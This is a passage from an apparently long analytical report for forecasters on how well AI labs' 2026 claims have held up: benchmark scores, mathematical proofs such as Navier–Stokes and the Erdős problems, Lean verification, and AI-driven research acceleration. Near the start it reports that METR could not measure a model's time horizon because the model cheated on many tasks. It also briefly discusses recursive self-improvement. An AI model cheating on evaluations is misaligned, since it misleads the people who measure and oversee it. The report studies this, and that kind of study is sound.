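| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. On that basis, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success assumes the model could have completed all those tasks honestly, which is probably too generous. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the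 longest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a capable model.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Forecasters should do the same. They should be especially careful with questions about whether a model's time horizon will exceed a threshold such as 24 hours, because Sol would fall short under METR's usual rule but pass under either of the others.

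METR's independence was also limited, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR understood that the review was only for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. But it warned that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

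### Faults in the tests

A test can be unreliable even when the laboratory and the checker both report their results honestly. Before a program can mark a model's answer, it has to find that answer in the text the model wrote. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, found that changing the rules for finding the answer could change a score by as much as 79.7 percentage points on the same text. On another of the benchmarks, accepting "plausible" answers as well as correct ones raised scores by as much as 30 points.

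More familiar tests have similar problems. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has reported scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, because the scores came from different harnesses. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and reports others found by rerunning three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. On one test, the official record gave a score of zero to a model called Pythia because its recorded answers were blank. In the rerun, Pythia did answer and scored low but above zero.

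If 5% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. A score of 99% would then be suspicious, because the model must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps after seeing them in training. The closer scores get to 100%, the more a forecaster needs to know about errors in the test. At low scores, a few bad questions matter much less than the harness or the amount of computing used.

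These faults can raise or lower a model's score, whether a laboratory or an outsider runs the test. When two scores for the same model disagree, forecasters should first check whether the testers used the same questions, harness and marking rules. If they didn't, the gap is poor evidence that anybody exaggerated.

### Why famous failures give no base rate

Epoch's GPQA comparison is the closest thing to an estimate of what share of all announced scores hold up. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison across many benchmarks and laboratories.

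Announced scores are hard to check, partly because outsiders rarely repeat a laboratory's tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Laboratories also leave out details that others would need to repeat the tests. In 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had reported scores, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for, and the outsiders' reports contained only about 17% of them.

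Companies that let anyone download their models don't do much better. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on such models. Only eight included any third-party testing, and 22 copied some or all of the competing models' scores from other reports. Copied scores may come from tests run under different conditions, so a new model can appear to beat a rival that would have scored just as well under the same conditions.

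Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, Reuel and colleagues found that the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences may be between two outside organisations, or may come from different test settings, so the figure doesn't show how often developers exaggerated. Organisations may also be more likely to repeat a test if they already doubt the first result. On a broader count of pairings with scores from more than one party, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold.

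News coverage makes failures look more common than they are. Suppose outsiders check 100 scores and find that 90 hold up and ten don't. If journalists write about nine of the failures but only nine of the confirmations, someone who follows the news will hear of equal numbers of each and conclude that half of all scores are wrong, when the true figure is 10%.

The o3 and Llama 4 cases became famous because the gaps were large, so forecasters can't use them to estimate how common such gaps are. They are more useful as examples of what can go wrong.

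Epoch's sample avoids this problem because Epoch didn't choose models for their scandals, but the sample has only seven scores. Even if 35% of developers' scores were seriously inflated, a random sample of seven would include no seriously inflated scores about 5% of the time. Epoch's seven also weren't chosen at random. They came from leading developers' best models, which outsiders were always likely to test.

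## How announced discoveries have held up

A discovery is harder to check than a benchmark score, which outsiders can verify by rerunning the test. People may dispute whether the discovery is correct, whether it is new, or how much of the work the AI system did. A claim can be right on one of these points and badly wrong on another.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks many of them as "open". In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten of these problems, which he called "previously unsolved", and had partly solved another eleven. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a paper that solved it,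 and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know of. The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised.

The false part of the claim was "previously unsolved". An expert who checked only the mathematics could have approved every solution and still missed the mistake, but asking Bloom would have exposed it. The word "found" added to the confusion because it can mean either worked out or looked up. The Decoder reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, used the same phrase although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

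Forecasters who had raised their estimates of AI's mathematical ability because of Weil's post should then have lowered them to roughly their earlier level. They had little reason to go lower, because GPT-5 had found papers that the person who runs the site had missed, and Terence Tao considered literature searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

AI tools solved an open Erdős problem within three months of the October mistake, so forecasters who took that mistake as a sign that it wouldn't happen within a year were wrong. In January 2026 Tao wrote that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on their own, and that he knew of no earlier solution in print. By September, Scientific American had reported an AI solution to an 80-year-old Erdős problem.

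### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians want to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. Real water can't reach infinite speed, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid properly. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000.

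Clay's official statement lists four ways to win the prize, labelled A to D. A and B require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever with no outside force on the fluid. C and D require an example of blowup and allow a smooth outside force.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an unreleased system had produced an example satisfying statements C and D of the problem. In this example, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

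OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of the work. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of AI agents, which could run code and message each other, to work on all the unsolved ones, with separate groups for the different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), in about 50 hours.

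OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

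OpenAI's staff intervened during the 88 hours that the 10,000 agents worked on the problem. They chose where to concentrate the effort and switched the agents to an improved version of the model partway through. The company also tried the other five Millennium problems then open and reported no solution to any of them, so one success in six attempts is a fairer summary than a single success. But OpenAI cut those five attempts short, so they are weak evidence that the system would have failed had it continued.

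#### When the documents became public

Early reports disagreed about whether anyone could check OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. At 15:26 UTC on 8 September, *Navier-Stokes in the news* (Cook, 2026) could describe only rumours. OpenAI presented its result to reporters on a call that day. At 20:03 UTC, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had not published the proof.

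OpenAI's announcement of 8 September offered both a written proof and Lean code, which followed the press call within hours. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), a later paper by specialists, gives the same date for the release of the 166-page manuscript. On 9 September, Cook (2026) noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI had posted the two versions at the same time. Stan's report was therefore soon out of date, if it wasn't already when it appeared.

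A follow-up article, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, confirmed the release but misjudged what OpenAI had proved. The article took OpenAI's statement that the company did not intend to claim the prize as a sign that it doubted its result. It also treated the outside force as a possible disqualification, although versions C and D of Clay's problem allow a force. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), a technical paper written within days of the announcement, explains that the theorem addresses C and D but not the unforced versions. A contract on a blowup with no outside force would therefore still have been open.

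The price of a contract on the prize itself should hardly have moved. The Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay considers a solution only after it has been in a qualifying publication for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if OpenAI's paper had appeared in such a publication on the day of the announcement, Clay could not have considered it before September 2028.

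#### Credit and training data

The rumour OpenAI heard was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who announced the Riemann proof two months later. They were using AI models to extend a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blowups by designing outside forces that were only partly smooth. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Buckmaster obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a fully smooth force.

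| Date in September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI hears the rumour and starts work |
| 5 | Its agents reach a Navier–Stokes solution |
| 6 | The Lean check finishes, and OpenAI contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler result and two related ones, with Lean code |
| 8 | OpenAI holds its press call and publishes its proof and Lean code |

Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method. Bubeck, speaking for OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the company's and said its system had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. Howlett notes, however, that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

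The pair had also kept drafts of unpublished work in Codex, an OpenAI product. OpenAI said on 8 September that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. By late November it was more definite. The Hindustan Times quotes it as saying that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way". The Next Web pointed out that outsiders cannot check such a statement because they cannot inspect the training process.

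This affects what the proof shows about the AI system, though not whether the proof is correct. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour suggested that a Millennium problem was within reach, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers already contained the basic approach. If the pair's drafts did help to train the model, it had a further advantage that it won't have on most problems.

On either account, the proof is strong evidence that AI can finish a hard problem when experts have already found a promising approach, but much weaker evidence that it can solve problems for which nobody has found one.

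#### Its standing in December 2026

Specialists soon began working through the proof. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrote the part that constructs the main flow so that other mathematicians could follow it. Lei and Ren called OpenAI's work a major advance and claimed no original contribution. The companion paper, *Part II*, which appeared in November, deals with the errors that remain after this step and the rapid oscillations that cancel them. Others used OpenAI's solution as a starting point for new work, including *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026).

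People are unlikely to put this much effort into a proof they expect to turn out wrong. But they can explain part of a proof, or build on it, without having refereed all of it.

Mathematical institutions have been more cautious. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and promised a "deliberately unhurried" process. Almost three months later, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, noted that OpenAI's solution had not been verified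 as confidently as the Riemann proof.

The theorem is very probably true, and the main evidence for it is the Lean code. It is less certain that every step of the 166-page paper is sound, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted the result.

### What a Lean check guarantees

To use Lean, an author types in definitions, a theorem and a proof whose steps a program can check. If the program accepts the code, and the code contains no skipped steps or extra assumptions, the theorem follows from Lean's basic axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

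People still have to confirm that the theorem typed into Lean is the problem they care about, because a small difference could matter. With the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, anyone can invent a flow whose speed becomes infinite at noon, then use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force also becomes infinite at noon, which makes the example worthless. The prize problem is hard because the force has to stay smooth at and after the moment of blowup. If the typed theorem required a smooth force only before noon, Lean could accept an easy proof of something uninteresting.

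Experts can usually check the statement of a theorem much faster than its proof, which helps explain how the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib could certify Alpöge's 17 million lines of code within a day. Experts may still have a little doubt. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put his confidence in that proof at 98 or 99%, according to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

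#### Two proofs of one theorem

A Lean check also doesn't show that a written proof accompanying the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

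The team found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper controls a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so the paper's claim is slightly stronger than what the code proves. The paper and the code also use different methods to bound the effect of pressure, and they reach different bounds.

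Bastounis and colleagues argued that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, though they did not claim it was wrong. They reasoned that an AI asked only for code that passes need not preserve the original argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the AI has to find a different argument.

The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. His opinion is especially useful because he was looking for faults. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two different proofs.

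Forecasters should treat "The theorem is true" and "The paper has no serious errors" as separate questions. If a referee found a mistake in the paper, the probability that the theorem is true should fall only slightly, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the paper. A trader who saw a headline about a flaw in OpenAI's proof would need to find out whether the flaw was in the paper or the Lean proof.

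Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still compare one paper with one body of code, though the work is slow.

Lean can't show that a proof is new either. It would have accepted correct versions of the Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found in the existing literature. It also doesn't provide the explanation that many mathematicians want from a proof. In its December statement, Clay stressed that its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

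### Claims released with something missing

On 26 October OpenAI announced results on three more famous problems. It released its model's work on two, the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it is mathematically well founded. But it withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, examined the claim.

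On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and that they published about a million lines of Lean code. They had not released the written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully.

The committee's approval was not independent verification, because OpenAI chose its members. The published code largely makes up for this, since other experts can now run the check and read the statement. For the 15 days before the code was published, outsiders had only OpenAI's word and the names of five physicists who had not yet reached a conclusion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's own mathematical advisory panel objected to such arrangements, warning that giving selected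 people early access risks biased selection and lets a company benefit from their reputations. The panel also recommended that companies publish information about how they select tasks, which would help outsiders estimate how many failures there were for each success.

The Yang–Mills result covers only half of a Millennium problem. The other half, the mass gap, involves showing that the theory predicts no massless particles. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that he guessed a solution was "pretty far off". OpenAI's model could build on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s to prove existence, but Witten knows of nothing similar for the mass gap. Anyone forecasting when AI will solve the whole problem should give that difference more weight than the number of Millennium problems recently solved.

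On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster also published a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. The Riemann proof was ready for a complete check, but the Navier–Stokes paper was not, because it came without a file of numerical data that readers need to check one key step. Alpöge and Buckmaster promised in the paper to release the file later. As of 22 November, nobody outside the team had checked the Navier–Stokes claim, according to the Hindustan Times.

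OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October, when *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

With so many manuscripts, forecasters should expect some mistakes. If each of the 722 had a 99% chance of being correct, about seven would be wrong, and the chance that all were right would be less than 0.1% if the errors were independent. Forecasters could therefore infer very little about the rest from one failed manuscript. The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of progress, because a minor lemma counts as much as a famous conjecture.

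### Claims outside mathematics

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then published *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in which a research group in Copenhagen gave a different account, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

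Both accounts could be true, because "helped to discover" can mean anything from finding the system to tidying up an analysis. Forecasters mainly need to know what Claude would have found without the Copenhagen group's results. An outsider would need the full record of prompts and files to work that out, and repeating the experiments would not help.

Two older claims about materials also led to disputes over novelty. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that were the most likely to be stable. GNoME had predicted the crystals by computer, and laboratories had made only a tiny fraction of them. In a 2024 critique, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reported little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained rare radioactive elements,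 and others were minor variations on known compounds.

The criticism of GNoME did not show that its calculations were wrong. A list of plausible crystals can help researchers decide what to try, but the announcement led readers to imagine millions of usable materials. Someone forecasting how many new battery materials would reach the market should have changed their forecast only slightly in response.

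At the same time, the team running the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made a more concrete claim. It reported that the robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and it described the targets as novel. Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the published X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis had often misidentified the products, and that many were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the A-Lab team had assumed.

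The robots mixed, heated and measured samples with little human help, so the claim about automation held up better than the claim about discovery. The team had published enough data for its critics to find the problem.

### Sorting the cases

The verdicts in this table apply to what an ordinary reader would have taken each announcement to mean.

| Claim | Released at first | Who checked it, and when | Standing on 4 December 2026 |
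|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | A social-media post | Bloom, within days | False |
| GNoME found 2.2 million new crystals | A paper and a list of the most stable crystals | Cheetham and Seshadri, within months | True but narrower than presented |
| The A-Lab made 41 novel materials | A paper and X-ray data | Leeman and colleagues, within months | Narrower at best; critics reject the claim of novelty |
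| Riemann Hypothesis | A four-page note and Lean code | Lean and Mathlib maintainers, in one day | True |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | A written proof and Lean code | Several groups of specialists, over three months | Very probably true; prize undecided |
| Yang–Mills existence | An announcement | OpenAI's chosen committee, in 15 days | Very probably true |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | A paper without a necessary data file | No outside check reported | Undecided |
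| The 722 manuscripts | Manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | No overall check reported | Undecided as a group |
| Claude and the enzyme system | An announcement | The Copenhagen group disputes the credit | Claude's share undecided |

On the first day, the announcements differed most clearly in whether a hostile expert could have checked the central claim without the laboratory's help. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes announcements came with Lean code that anyone could run, while Weil's post about the Erdős problems came with nothing comparable. The Yang–Mills claim was first announced without public evidence and still held up, so a missing proof was a reason for forecasters to wait, not to assume the claim was false.

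Words such as "new", "novel" and "previously unsolved" deserved more suspicion than the technical results. Critics of the Erdős, GNoME and A-Lab claims mainly disputed that the results were new. In such cases, a general expert can be less useful to a forecaster than the person who maintains the relevant list or database, such as Bloom, who knew at once what "open" meant on his Erdős problems site.

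The speaker's record was a less reliable guide. Bubeck took part in OpenAI's mistaken Erdős claim and defended its Navier–Stokes proof eleven months later. Someone who dismissed the proof because of the earlier mistake would have ignored the Lean code, which was much better evidence. The record was more relevant to statements nobody could check, such as how the work began and whether the pair's drafts had contributed to it.

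The size of a claim was not a good guide to whether it would hold up either. Solving a Millennium problem was a far more surprising claim than solving ten lesser-known Erdős problems, so it deserved a lower prior, but OpenAI provided much stronger evidence for the Millennium claim.

Like the famous benchmark disputes, these nine cases can't give a base rate, because all of them were prominent enough to attract reporters or critics. Five come from mathematics in the last four months of the period. It is also easy to find features that separate nine cases after learning how they turned out. All three Lean-checked claims about famous problems have survived so far, but that would happen one time in eight even if half of such claims failed. Confidence in the next one should rest on how Lean works and on whether people have checked the formal statement. Announcements about enzymes or crystals have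 no equivalent check, so the successes in mathematics are not a good reason to trust them.

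## Claims about internal progress and predictions with dates

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark or check a proof, but they can't inspect a laboratory's code, chat logs or unreleased models. Claims about internal progress are therefore the hardest to check, and they matter most to forecasts of very advanced AI. If AI is already speeding up AI research, better models will arrive sooner than past trends suggest. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and build its own successor without human help.

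### The share of code that AI writes

Google and Anthropic have both publicised the share of their code that AI writes, but the figure depends heavily on what the company counts. In June 2024, Google researchers reported that AI supplied 50% of the characters in its engineers' code. They counted only characters that engineers typed or accepted from the AI's suggestions, not anything pasted in. In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code at more than a quarter. The two figures probably measured different things, since Google's engineers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI over the summer.

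Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company thinks 80% may be too low, because its tracking system misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not from people.

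Neither company's figure measures how much faster the work gets done. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what a program should do and Claude then writes it in a minute, every line counts as Claude's. AI also writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the fixes didn't save anyone four years of work.

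Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control but was hinting at something much more frightening. He was right about the code figures, but Anthropic had also published some evidence about research.

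### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher by August, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

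Anthropic used its own models to assign these ratings. If the models credited Claude with leading tasks it didn't lead, the index would be too high, and outsiders can't check for this error because they can't read the underlying records.

The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could move a quarter of them up to that level while people still did nearly as much of the work as before. The index also doesn't account for the value of each task, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still have no part in the few most important decisions.

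Forecasters should be especially careful about extrapolating from these two figures. The share would reach 90% in late 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but around February 2027 if it followed an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points. Either kind of curve can be fitted perfectly to any two such points, so the fit doesn't help forecasters choose between them.

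Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement as a researcher by asking Claude models what they would have done at 129 moments in research sessions when a person had chosen a poor next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic put the second result in a footnote, and readers who miss it might think Claude's judgement was already better than a researcher's.

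### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern". It meant a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result.

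OpenAI's most quoted figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by adding up how long its AI agents ran and dividing by eight hours. An agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing counts as a full workday, and four agents attempting the same task for a day count as at least four. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure therefore measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

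Success rates would be better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed researchers' tasks, and found that success generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can make a large difference. If agents clearly succeeded at 50 tasks out of 100, clearly failed at 20, and the other 30 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 71%, while the true rate could be anything from 50% to 80%.

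People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because interns need supervision too, but four to eight hours is well short of the "few days" in the definition.

OpenAI was fairly open about these weaknesses. It noted that its researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power, that agents did very little high-level planning, and that overall progress would probably be slower than the individual measures suggested. Its evidence strongly supports the claim that researchers now rely on agents every day, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the agents match a human intern.

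### From busier researchers to faster progress

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect if the other parts stay slow. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The researcher then works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would work only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

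Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR giving his own opinion, has used similar reasoning to ask what eight times as much code implies. If the rest of researchers' work originally took half their time and had to grow in proportion to their code, they could at most have doubled their output of code. Anthropic's engineers did far more than that, so either AI sped up their other work too or much of the extra code is less valuable than what they used to write, and the code figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

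Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't settle the question either. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true effect to be somewhat lower. By the autumn, people using the company's best internal model were reporting about twelve times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

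People are often wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR had experienced programmers do tasks with or without AI, assigned at random. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, cites this kind of evidence as a reason not to rely on staff surveys.

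Later trials were more favourable to AI. METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. Someone who can't imagine working without AI is unlikely to join a study that may forbid it. The trials are a good reason to distrust self-reports, but we can infer little from them about what Anthropic's researchers can do with better models and far more computing power.

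### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR published the best outside evidence, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November 2026. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and had interviewed about fifteen people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

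METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement behind this conclusion used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
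| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

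METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. This is a very large effect for a research organisation, but far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported for their own work.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster.

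A company about to sell shares might welcome a report that its progress has doubled. But METR also published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's willingness to publish that makes its headline estimate more credible, although the estimate still relies on data that Anthropic supplied.

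#### What outsiders had expected

Two months earlier, the writer Ramez Naam had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an explosion in AI progress was not imminent. He accepted that AI was helping to improve itself, but estimated that the effect would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of this argument, each improvement leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large, so the later improvements add just 11% to 25% to the original gain before they die out. If each improvement led to another at least as large, progress would keep building.

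According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's supporting points was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That was a defensible reading of public data. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. METR could also see the scores of models that Anthropic had not released, which made the acceleration much clearer.

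METR's result doesn't refute Naam's main argument, since research can double in speed without setting off runaway acceleration. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

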